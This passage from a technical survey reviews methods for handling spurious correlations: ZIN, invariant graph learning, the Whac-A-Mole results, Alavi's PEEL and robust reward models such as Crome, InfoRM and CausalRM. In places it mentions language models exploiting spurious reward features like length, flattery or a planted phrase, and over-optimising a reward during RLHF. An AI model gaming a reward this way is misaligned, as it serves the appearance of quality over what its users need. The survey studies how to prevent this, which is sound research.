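- For every spurious feature, some division based on $A$ makes its link to the label change. Otherwise, ZIN would keep that feature.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN can fail if either of these conditions is violated. They also prove that the two conditions are sufficient if the model is flexible enough, every feature adds some information about the label, and adding another feature can't cancel a spurious feature's penalty. The main proof covers selection among features that the learner can observe separately. An extension covers linear mixtures of features, but neural networks in general have no such guarantee. The related method in *Bayesian Environment Invariant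 Regression* (2026) also requires that spurious features do not exactly compensate for an invariant feature that the model leaves out.

The first condition explains why ZIN doesn't create environments from the inputs and labels. A method that freely assigns each example to an environment, as EIIL does, could put every example labelled 1 in one environment and every example labelled 0 in the other. The environment would then reveal the label, and even X1 would look unstable. For the same reason, the auxiliary variable must not be a direct cause or effect of the label.

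An experiment on satellite data shows the effect of this choice. Models were trained to identify the type of land cover at locations outside Africa, then tested on locations in Africa. ERM scored 58.3%. ZIN scored 66.1% using latitude and longitude but 62.5% using climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to climate being useful for predicting land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% without any auxiliary variable, so its assumption probably suited this data set.

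In the house-price experiment, the auxiliary variable was the year of construction. The training data covered houses built from 1900 to 1950, and the test data covered later ones. ZIN's mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with the training period divided into decades. ZIN may have done better than IRM because it learned its own division of the years.

The last example comes closest to not needing a named feature. In CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and gender was the spurious feature. ZIN received up to seven other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, 63.5% with four, and 67.3% with all seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender. Some of the annotations, such as "big nose", may have acted as proxies for gender. The "high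 cheekbones" annotation may also violate the first condition, since smiling raises the cheeks.

A designer who uses ZIN doesn't have to name gender as a spurious feature, but must still judge which records are suitable. Both conditions refer to the invariant or spurious features, which are still unknown, so the designer has to rely on knowledge of how the data arose.

### The same limit for graphs

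Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, found a corresponding limit for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In their model, one part of each graph has a stable relationship to the label, and another part has a relationship that varies between environments. If the two parts match the label equally often in the pooled data, exchanging their roles leaves the data unchanged, so no learner can identify the stable part in both cases.

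Generating new environments doesn't solve this. Some methods estimate which part of a graph is invariant, attach it to the supposedly spurious part of another graph, and keep the first graph's label. Chen and colleagues give an example with the same rates as the small data set, in which the invariant part matches the label 75% of the time and the spurious part 85%. If the method confuses the two parts, the spurious part still matches the label 85% of the time in the new graphs, but the invariant part matches it only 50% of the time. Training on these graphs increases the model's reliance on the spurious part.

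Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that would make learning possible. The link between each spurious part and the label must vary across environments, and the same part, invariant or spurious, must be the stronger predictor in every environment. They claim that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it seems not to. In both of Lin and colleagues' processes, the spurious feature's link to the label varies and X2 is the stronger predictor in every environment. Both processes therefore satisfy the assumptions, yet their pooled data are identical. A learner would need further information, such as the size of the invariant part, which Chen and colleagues' theorem takes as given.

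Their method, GALA, also trains a first model and compares the examples it gets right with those it gets wrong. GALA did well on four artificial data sets. When the invariant part matched the label 70% of the time and the spurious part 90%, it scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM. It scored 84.3% when the invariant part matched 80% of the time and the spurious part 60%. But none of the four data sets was a copy of another with the invariant and spurious parts swapped, so the experiment didn't repeat the test that EIIL failed.

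### Features that are partly relevant

Even someone who knew exactly how the data arose could not say which features to remove, because "spurious" has no single definition. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two uses of the word in work on language. Under the first, any correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious, including the one between the word "brilliant" and positive film reviews. Under the second, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation, so "brilliant" is a legitimate feature.

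The answer also depends on which changes in conditions the designer cares about. As with the green pasture, using X2 does no harm as long as its link to the label stays the same.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show that some features can mislead a model and still be necessary for the right answer. Negation in natural language inference is one example. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, but only because of the word "not". A model must use the word, even though it shouldn't predict a contradiction whenever the word appears. By contrast, the name of a film's director is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so replacing it shouldn't change the prediction.

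Joshi and colleagues describe this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change it to this label. A director's name scores low on both, while the word "not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency.

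They compared two spurious features in MNLI: a pair of exclamation marks that they had added mostly to examples labelled neutral, and the share of words that the two sentences have in common. Word overlap is often necessary for entailment, because changing a shared word usually breaks the entailment. It isn't sufficient, because "the actor paid the doctor" and "the doctor paid the actor" use the same words.

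When the labels were balanced so that neither feature predicted them in training, models trained on examples with exclamation marks did about as well on examples without them, but models trained on sentences with high overlap did poorly on those with low overlap. Removing exclamation marks from a model's internal representation had little effect on accuracy. Removing overlap reduced accuracy considerably, because the model needs overlap in combination with other features.

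Necessary features also make it harder to measure how much a model relies on them. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. It scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a dataset written to expose reliance on overlap, and 93.6% on similar pairs from MNLI. HANS also tests grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so the lower score doesn't measure only reliance on overlap.

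Answer length is more like negation than like a director's name. Cutting a thorough answer to a third of its length would usually remove something useful, but padding a poor answer wouldn't make it thorough. A reward model should therefore respond to length only when the extra words add content. Neither an IRM penalty nor an MMD penalty on length makes this distinction directly. Joshi and colleagues note that estimating the two probabilities requires altered examples and people to judge them. For length, this would mean shortening good answers, padding poor ones and asking annotators to compare the results with the originals.

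## What happens to the spurious features that nobody listed?

An MMD penalty on answer length leaves a reward model free to use flattery, or any other spurious feature unrelated to length. The penalty may even make those features more harmful. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed that removing one spurious feature from an image classifier often made it do worse when another one misled it.

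### Two spurious features in one picture

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a data set of pictures that each show a car in front of a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. An urban car usually appears in a place such as an alley, next to something like a fire hydrant, while a country car might appear on a forest road next to a cow. The mismatches are independent, so the background and the object both fail to match the car in only 0.25% of the pictures. The paper's supplement reports 8,000 training images, so this happens in 20 of them.

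The table shows how many points of accuracy a model loses, compared with data like the training data, when one or both features point to the wrong type of car. Group DRO received labels for both features or for only one:

| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
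| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

With labels for the background alone, Group DRO lost much less accuracy than ERM when the background was misleading, but more than twice as much when the object was. Three other methods showed the same pattern. Whichever feature had labels, the accuracy loss from the other grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. In the hardest case, when both features were misleading, every method with partial labels still did better than ERM.

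Methods that infer the spurious feature from a first model's mistakes had a similar problem, because that model learned the two features at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT used the mistakes from the first pass, the loss from a misleading background fell to 8.1 points and the loss from a misleading object rose to 13.3. When it used the mistakes from the second pass, the losses were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

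### Why removing one feature can do harm

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, a single-author preprint, explains this effect with a simple linear model. The label has two equally common values. One invariant feature and several spurious ones each match it at a fixed rate, and they err independently once the label is known. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives a feature that matches the label with probability $p$ a weight equal to its log-odds:

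$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A feature adds its weight to the total if it points to the correct label and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The model is right when the total is positive. To cover a spurious feature, the designer trains the model on edited examples in which that feature's value is random. The feature then matches the label half the time, so its weight is log(1), or zero. The other weights stay the same.

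Suppose that the invariant feature matches the label 85% of the time, a spurious feature S1 matches it 90% of the time and another, S2, matches it 80% of the time. Their weights are 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. (The worked examples in this section are original to this report.) The table gives the total for examples in which the invariant feature is right:

| Features covered | Neither misleads | Only S1 misleads | Only S2 misleads | Both mislead |
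|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 0.92 | 2.55 | −1.85 |
| S2 | 3.93 | −0.46 | 3.93 | −0.46 |
| S1 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

When neither spurious feature is covered, the model is wrong only if both mislead. Covering only S2, the weaker one, makes the model wrong whenever S1 misleads. Covering only S1 makes it right on every group, although S2 keeps its full weight. Which feature is covered therefore matters more here than how many are covered.

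Covering a feature makes the model wrong on a group it previously got right if the feature pointed to the correct label there and the total before covering was positive but no larger than the feature's weight. When only S1 misleads, the total is 0.92 and S2 contributes 1.39 to it, so covering S2 lowers the total to −0.47 and the model gets that group wrong.

The weight of S1 is 2.20 both before and after the designer covers S2, so the model relies on S1 no more than it did, but it has lost a feature that offset S1's errors. The UrbanCars losses may have the same explanation. Two features that each match the label 95% of the time both have a weight of 2.94, so when only one of them is misleading, they cancel and the prediction depends on the car itself. Once the designer covers the background, a misleading object can outweigh the car. Li and colleagues describe their results as greater reliance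 on the other feature, but accuracy alone can't distinguish greater reliance from the loss of an offsetting feature.

The same arithmetic applies to IRM and MMD penalties. In this linear model, a conditional MMD penalty defined only for S2 forces the weight on S2 to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Full IRM would give the same result if the strength of S2 varied between the environments and that of S1 did not.

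### What the worst-group guarantee covers

Alavi proves that, in this model, covering another feature never lowers accuracy in the worst group. That group consists of the examples in which every uncovered spurious feature misleads, so its total is the invariant feature's weight minus the weights of all the uncovered spurious features. Covering one more feature means one fewer weight is subtracted. In the example, covering S2 raises the lowest total from −1.85 to −0.46, and covering S1 instead raises it to 0.35.

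But a rise from −1.85 to −0.46 doesn't correct a single answer, and real test data contain a mixture of groups. The next table shows overall accuracy when a spurious feature's match rate reverses, from 90% to 10% for S1 and from 80% to 20% for S2. It includes the cases in which the invariant feature is wrong:

| Features covered | As in training | S1 reverses | S2 reverses | Both reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
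| None | 94% | 71% | 81% | 24% |
| S2 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| S1, or both | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The uncovered model predicts the label that the majority of the three features indicate. Once S2 is covered, S1 determines the prediction because it has more weight than the invariant feature. Covering S2 therefore lowers accuracy from 71% to 10% if S1 reverses, and from 24% to 10% even if both reverse. Worst-group accuracy is zero whether or not S2 is covered, so the theorem holds, but it gives a designer little protection in this case.

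The model can classify every group correctly even if some spurious features are left uncovered, as long as the invariant feature's weight exceeds the sum of their weights. Covering the features with the largest weights first meets this condition with the fewest features. However, a designer can't check the condition without knowing the weights of the features that nobody listed. Many weak features can also together outweigh the invariant feature. Five features that each match the label only 60% of the time, about as often as annotators prefer the longer answer, have a combined weight of 2.03, compared with 1.73 for the invariant feature.

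### Edits that change the content

The theory so far assumes that each edit changes only the spurious feature. In practice, an edit can also change what the label depends on. For example, shortening a good answer may delete the step that made it good, but the edited answer keeps its "preferred" label. Automatic checks don't catch all such edits.

Let $\delta$ be the share of wrong edits among those that pass the check. If $p$ is the invariant feature's match rate and $q$ is the probability whose log-odds equal the total weight of the uncovered spurious features, every group is right as long as

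$$\delta < \frac{p-q}{2p-1}$$

With S1 covered and S2 uncovered, $q$ is 0.80 and the limit is 0.05/0.70, or about 7%. At that limit, the wrong edits have reduced the invariant feature's match rate in the training data from 85% to 80%, so that feature is no more reliable than S2. Covering both features lowers $q$ to 0.50 and raises the limit to 50%.

If the training data contain no noise and the uncovered spurious features always match the label, one wrong edit can be enough to make a linear model favour those features over the real ones. Suppose every cow stands on grass, and an edit replaces one cow with a camel but leaves the grass and the label "cow" unchanged. A linear model that fits this example must give the grass more weight than the animal, so it will misclassify a real camel on grass. In Alavi's simulation, one wrong edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero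 after 873 training steps. Regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting every example exactly, restored some tolerance of wrong edits.

### Tests of the theory on images

Alavi first tested these predictions on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on data like the training data and 0% in the worst group. Covering all four features raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that a network can reach using the animals alone.

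The network learned to ignore some spurious features but still relied on the rest. The experiment covered every subset of the four features and measured accuracy in every group, which gave 512 cases of adding one feature to the covered set. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of these cases, and 97.6% of those changes were in the direction the theory predicts. When the newly covered feature had pointed to the correct label and an uncovered one pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. In a version with eight features, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points in groups where only the other four pointed to the wrong label.

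One prediction was that accuracy would not change in groups where all the misleading features were already covered, but it fell by 8.5 points. Alavi's explanation is that the network often got the wrong answer from the animal itself, and the remaining spurious features had been correcting it.

The second test used photographs of birds with two spurious features, a background of land or water and a watermark. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% when the background was misleading. These losses are far smaller than in UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered and 98.2% with both covered.

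Wrong edits did more damage. With only the background covered, replacing the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below ERM's. Full coverage was more robust, as the theory predicts, but both limits Alavi had calculated beforehand were too high. Waterbirds made up only 21% of the data, and correcting for this imbalance lowered one limit from 10% to 3% and the other from 50% to 21%. The corrected limits match the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first prediction fail.

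Alavi also ran IRM on a rebuilt version of UrbanCars, with one environment for each combination of background and object. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 66.7%, and the drop in accuracy when both features were misleading shrank from 61.4 to 26.5 points. When only the background was misleading, accuracy dropped by 10.9 points, compared with 8.3 for ERM, but this difference is within the variation between runs. IRM is poorly suited to these environments because their class proportions differ. For example, the environment with an urban background and an urban object contains almost only urban cars.

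### Choosing what to cover

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn:

1. Propose several kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each kind to held-out examples and measure how much it changes the model's score, compared with edits that should not matter, such as mirroring the picture.
3. Check a sample of the influential edits, and discard any kind that too often changes the content.
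4. Retrain the model on edited examples, and repeat until no remaining kind of edit has an unusual effect.

In the linear model, this covers the features in order of weight, which reaches sufficient coverage soonest. Measuring the score is important because when several spurious features support the same answer, changing one of them moves the score but not the final prediction. In the test with eight features, a search for changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight features.

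PEEL still needs a list of candidate edits. A second version, MD-PEEL, builds this list from the model's mistakes. It compares pictures that the model gets wrong, or only just gets right, with the pictures the model is most confident about. A vision-language model writes captions for both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, for example that "a seaside setting" is more common in one set. Each hypothesis becomes an instruction to add or remove something.

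MD-PEEL carried out these instructions in two ways. The first used exact edits, which are possible when a benchmark's pictures consist of separate layers. The language model then only had to choose from a short list of operations that suited the benchmark. In the second, an image generator made the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a set of pictures of dog breeds in misleading locations, and Group DRO received labels for the spurious features:

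| Data set | ERM | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 80.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | not possible | 42.8% | 87.6% |
| Spawrious, easier split | 55.1% | not possible | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, harder split | 34.1% | not possible | 46.5% | 40.2% |

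Exact edits worked very well, but someone has to build the right operations beforehand. Generated edits are closer to what a designer would have in practice. They improved on ERM on five of the six data sets but beat Group DRO on only one. They seldom damaged the main object. They usually went wrong by failing to change the spurious feature, and on the bird and car pictures only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

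The search also missed some features. With generated edits, none of the three runs on the watermarked birds covered the watermark. On CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature for hair colour, the check rejected the direct edit of gender in one run because it often changed the person or the hair as well. The other two runs kept no edits.

In the only test on text, PEEL did worse than training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting. Alavi trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, the data set that exposes reliance on word overlap. ERM scored 59.0%, PEEL 62.4% and MD-PEEL 62.8%, while training on all 12 kinds of rewriting scored 64.7%. The search based on mistakes confirmed only features of style, not word overlap, which is the known problem in this task.

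The log-odds theorem has a short proof that readers can check, but the comparisons between methods deserve more caution. Alavi did not tune the competing methods, and JTT scored 80.6% on Waterbirds, compared with the 86.7% its developers reported. Alavi also discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, and that an AI model reviewed the proofs.

### Unlisted features that accompany a listed one

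Alavi's model assumes that the features are independent once the label is known, but in real data an unlisted feature often accompanies a listed one. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, found that penalties on a model's weights, including the standard L1 and L2 penalties, can suppress the features that determine the label along with the spurious ones. They also found that these penalties fail when spurious features correlate with concepts unknown to the designer.

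For example, suppose that length matches the label 80% of the time and that heavy formatting goes with length 90% of the time, whatever the label. If a penalty reduces the weight on length to zero, the model can use formatting instead, which still matches the label 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, so most of length's influence can remain.

An MMD penalty, which Hong and colleagues did not study, would handle this example better. It would also penalise the model's use of formatting, because that makes the outputs differ between long and short answers, but it would penalise the use of helpful detail that correlates with length for the same reason. The penalty would not affect an unlisted feature that is independent of length within each label, and that feature may do more harm once length no longer offsets it.

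### What tests on known features miss

Researchers usually test these methods on data in which the listed feature is absent or misleading. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that these tests can confirm that a model avoids the known feature, but not that it uses relevant ones. The survey adds that removing one spurious feature can lead a model to exploit others that nobody has identified.

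The example with S1 and S2 shows how misleading such a test can be. A designer who knows only about S2 would cover it and test the model on data in which S2 reverses. Accuracy on that data would rise from 81% to 90%, and the repair would look like a success. The test would not show that accuracy had fallen from 71% to 10% on data in which S1 reverses.

Li and colleagues found a real case of an unlisted spurious feature in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and the models they tested had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. When they added a watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. In the ordinary test set, where no carton picture had the watermark, the only hint of the problem was that ResNet-50 scored just 48% on cartons.

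Li and colleagues tried to reduce a network's reliance on texture, a spurious feature that researchers already knew about, and slightly increased its reliance on the watermark. They retrained the network's last layer on pictures with altered textures. The loss of accuracy on a standard texture test shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but adding the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Someone who ran only the texture test would have missed the second change.

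Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final classifier for each known type of spurious feature and combines their outputs. On UrbanCars it reduced the losses to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but the designer must name every type of spurious feature in advance, and Li and colleagues leave unknown types to future work.

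Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. For language models, the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how several spurious features affect one another as a question for future research, which is harder to answer when some of the features are unknown. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing reliance on several spurious features at once. It suggests that the method faces a difficulty because it works on individual pixels or tokens, and a single token can carry information about more than one spurious feature.

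## Can a reward model be made robust without a list of biases?

An MMD penalty covers only the factors that a designer names, and two groups of researchers have built reward models to address this limit. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that many existing methods "target only prespecified spurious factors, potentially missing unknown correlates". Their method, Crome, teaches the reward model what makes an answer good. Yang and colleagues likewise object that ODIN and the MMD penalty require "explicitly specifying the spurious variables to be controlled", when it is hard to anticipate everything that a language model might exploit. Their method, CausalRM, tries to separate the causes of preference from everything else represented inside the model.

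### How Crome builds its training data

Crome is closely related to RRM, a simpler method from 2024. RRM adds training pairs that match a relevant answer with an answer to a different question, and it labels the relevant one as better. An off-topic answer can be long, polite and neatly formatted and still lose, so these features become less useful for predicting the label. RRM needs no list of biases, but it mainly teaches relevance. It gives the reward model little help in choosing between two relevant answers when one is longer and the other is more accurate.

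Crome adds comparisons of that kind. Srivastava and colleagues assume that a few causes, such as accuracy, determine the quality of an answer, and that their relation to quality would stay the same with different annotators or a different source of answers. The method has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five qualities that make an answer good.
2. For each quality, it rewrites preferred answers to be worse in that respect and rejected answers to be better, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version gets the "preferred" label.
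3. Crome attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs, and Crome discards those that it already handles well.
5. The final reward model trains on the original data and the remaining new pairs.

One published example is a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The language model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities that matter. It made the preferred answer less accurate by replacing the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter, and it worsened the format by turning the table into running text.

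The ties are there because a rewrite can change more than one thing. If the clearer answers are also longer, the reward model may learn to favour length along with clarity. When the question is about something else entirely, neither answer is any use, so a model that still prefers the longer one is responding to something other than quality. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

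$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(\Delta) + \log \mathrm{sigmoid}(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

The filter in step 4 removes a preference pair if the first model gives the right answer a probability of at least 80%. It removes a tie if the model gives each answer a probability between 30% and 70%. In the ties that remain, an ordinary reward model clearly prefers one of two irrelevant answers, so these are the ties where a spurious feature is most likely to be affecting the preference. After filtering, the training data are about 3.5 times as large as the original 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback collection.

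### What Crome achieved

Srivastava and colleagues trained two types of reward model. A pairwise model reads both answers and picks one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks the model to choose the better of two answers on chat, safety and reasoning tasks:

| Language model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
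|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18% | 82.04% | 83.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75% | 66.23% | 70.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% |

Crome's lead over RRM ranges from 1.1 to 5.5 points. (The paper's abstract gives the largest average gain as 5.4 points, and its introduction as 4.5.) Only the Gemma-2-9B figures are averages over three training runs, so the smallest lead, on Qwen2.5-7B, could be due to chance.

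Most of the improvement came from safety and reasoning. With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, Crome scored 87.1% on safety and RRM scored 74.7%, but RRM was unusually weak there, scoring below the ordinary model's 77.5%. On reasoning, Crome scored 94.4% and RRM scored 87.3%. On the harder chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, tests whether a reward model still picks the right answer after changes that should not matter, such as paraphrasing, typing errors, extra quotation marks or comments in computer code. Its data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt them from the published description. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model scored 60.0% with ordinary training, 64.7% with RRM and 72.7% with Crome. The Bradley-Terry version scored 61.5%, 65.7% and 69.8% respectively. On held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback itself,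 Crome's pairwise model scored 74.0%, slightly below the ordinary model's 74.6%, so the advantage appeared only on data that differed from the training data.

They also tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome picked with those that an ordinary reward model picked:

| Answers to choose from | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided cases |
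|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome won two thirds of the decided cases against the ordinary model at every N, so the table shows a steady advantage rather than a growing one. Srivastava and colleagues take Crome's rising win rate as evidence that it withstands rare spurious features, which tend to appear at large N, but the ordinary model's win rate rose in proportion. The comparison with RRM shows the same pattern.

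On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, choosing among more answers made the results less safe with every reward model, though less so with Crome than with the ordinary model. As the number of answers (N) increased from 2 to 32, the share of prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model.

### A list of causes in place of a list of biases

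Crome doesn't require anyone to name length or flattery, but the language model has to name the causes of quality, which is also a form of pre-specification. The list for the global warming question includes format and conciseness, although the same paper gives formatting and length as examples of spurious features. Including format is reasonable here, because the user asked for a table. But the language model's list then determines, question by question, whether a feature should affect the reward. If the list wrongly includes a feature, the rewritten pairs will train the reward model to reward it.

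Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data cannot in general identify the invariant features, so additional information is needed. Crome gets it from a language model's judgement, and the results depend on which model is used. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B, a model with openly available weights, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench. They interpret the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge. A more direct test would be to have the same model rewrite answers to be better or worse overall, without naming any causes.

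The rewrites also change features they are supposed to leave alone. To make the global warming answer less clear, the language model deleted an example about clearing forests and the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat. This made the answer shorter and less complete as well as less clear, so training on the resulting pair also rewards length.

A theorem in the paper shows that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of causes and only on the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Going from a thousand spurious features to a million would only about double the number of rewritten pairs needed for the same sampling error. However, the theorem assumes that rewriting a cause leaves every spurious feature unchanged and that the model learns only from the rewritten pairs. Crome also trains on the original comparisons, where the spurious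 features still predict the label. A rewritten pair whose answers have the same length does not directly reduce the weight on length, because length does not affect the difference between their scores.

The ties with unrelated questions are meant to remove the features that change along with the causes, but a reward model could satisfy them and keep its bias. Suppose, in an example original to this report, the model gives every off-topic answer a score of zero but adds a point for every extra 100 tokens when an answer is on topic. The answers in each tie then get equal scores, but the model still favours longer answers to every real question. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say the model should learn from these ties to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant.

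Ties between relevant answers would close this loophole, and one of the variants they tested creates them. It rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one, keeps the rejected answer's style, and labels the two as equally good answers to the original question. This variant did best on reWordBench, which fits the objection, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. But the rewritten content did not always match, and some features of style changed along with it. Training on the rewrites without any ties did worse than every variant with ties.

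Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rewrites add noise and that robustness to entirely new kinds of spurious feature "remains an empirical question". The benchmarks do not settle that question, because reWordBench consists of changes its designers thought of, and neither benchmark directly measures a preference for longer or more flattering answers.

### Compressing the representation

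Another approach is to limit how much the reward model can know about an answer. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced the information bottleneck to reward modelling, and also used the compressed representation to detect when a language model was over-optimising the reward. An encoder turns each answer into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and the reward is calculated from a random draw. In the notation of the first section, the objective in the later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), is to maximise

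$$\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big) - \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x,y^+)\,\|\,\psi\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x,y^-)\,\|\,\psi\big)\Big]$$

averaged over the preference data. Here $S$ is the compressed representation, $\psi$ is a reference distribution that is the same for all answers, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If every answer had the distribution $\psi$, the representation would contain no information about any of them. Recording a feature moves the distribution away from $\psi$ and so has a cost, and the model records only the features that improve its predictions enough to justify it.

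This needs no list and tends to remove features unrelated to preference. But it keeps whatever predicts preference in the training data, including spurious features. In the small data set from the first section, a bottleneck with room for only one feature would keep the spurious feature X2, because it matches the label more often than X1 does.

### CausalRM's two representations

CausalRM extends InfoRM by splitting the representation in two. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers $h$. The encoder then produces a "causal" part $z_c$ with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part $z_n$ with 512. Four components determine what each part contains:

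- **Reward head.** It calculates the score from $z_c$ alone.
- **Bottleneck.** A KL penalty on each part makes storing information costly.
- **Reconstruction.** A decoder has to recover $h$ from the two parts together, so that the encoder can't simply discard most of the information.
- **Adversarial head.** It tries to predict the preference from $z_n$, while the encoder learns to make this prediction fail.

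The language model and the encoder are trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(z_c) + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}(z_c) + \lambda_n\,\mathrm{KL}(z_n) + \lambda_r\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 - \lambda_a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(z_n)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward head, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the adversarial head. The adversarial head itself minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. A gradient reversal layer handles the conflict by flipping the sign of the adversarial head's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

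An earlier section reported that CausalRM outperformed MMD penalties on length and on a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues also compared it with InfoRM and with GoalRM, which trains the representation to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. The table gives accuracy on unaltered conversations, the fall in accuracy on familiar conversations when the phrase was planted, and the share of mathematics problems that a language model solved after RLHF with each reward model:

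| Reward model | Familiar conversations | New conversation data sets | Fall due to the phrase | Familiar mathematics, after RLHF | New mathematics, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.7% | 11.4 points | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 60.7% | 8.9 points | 72.5% | 88.5% |
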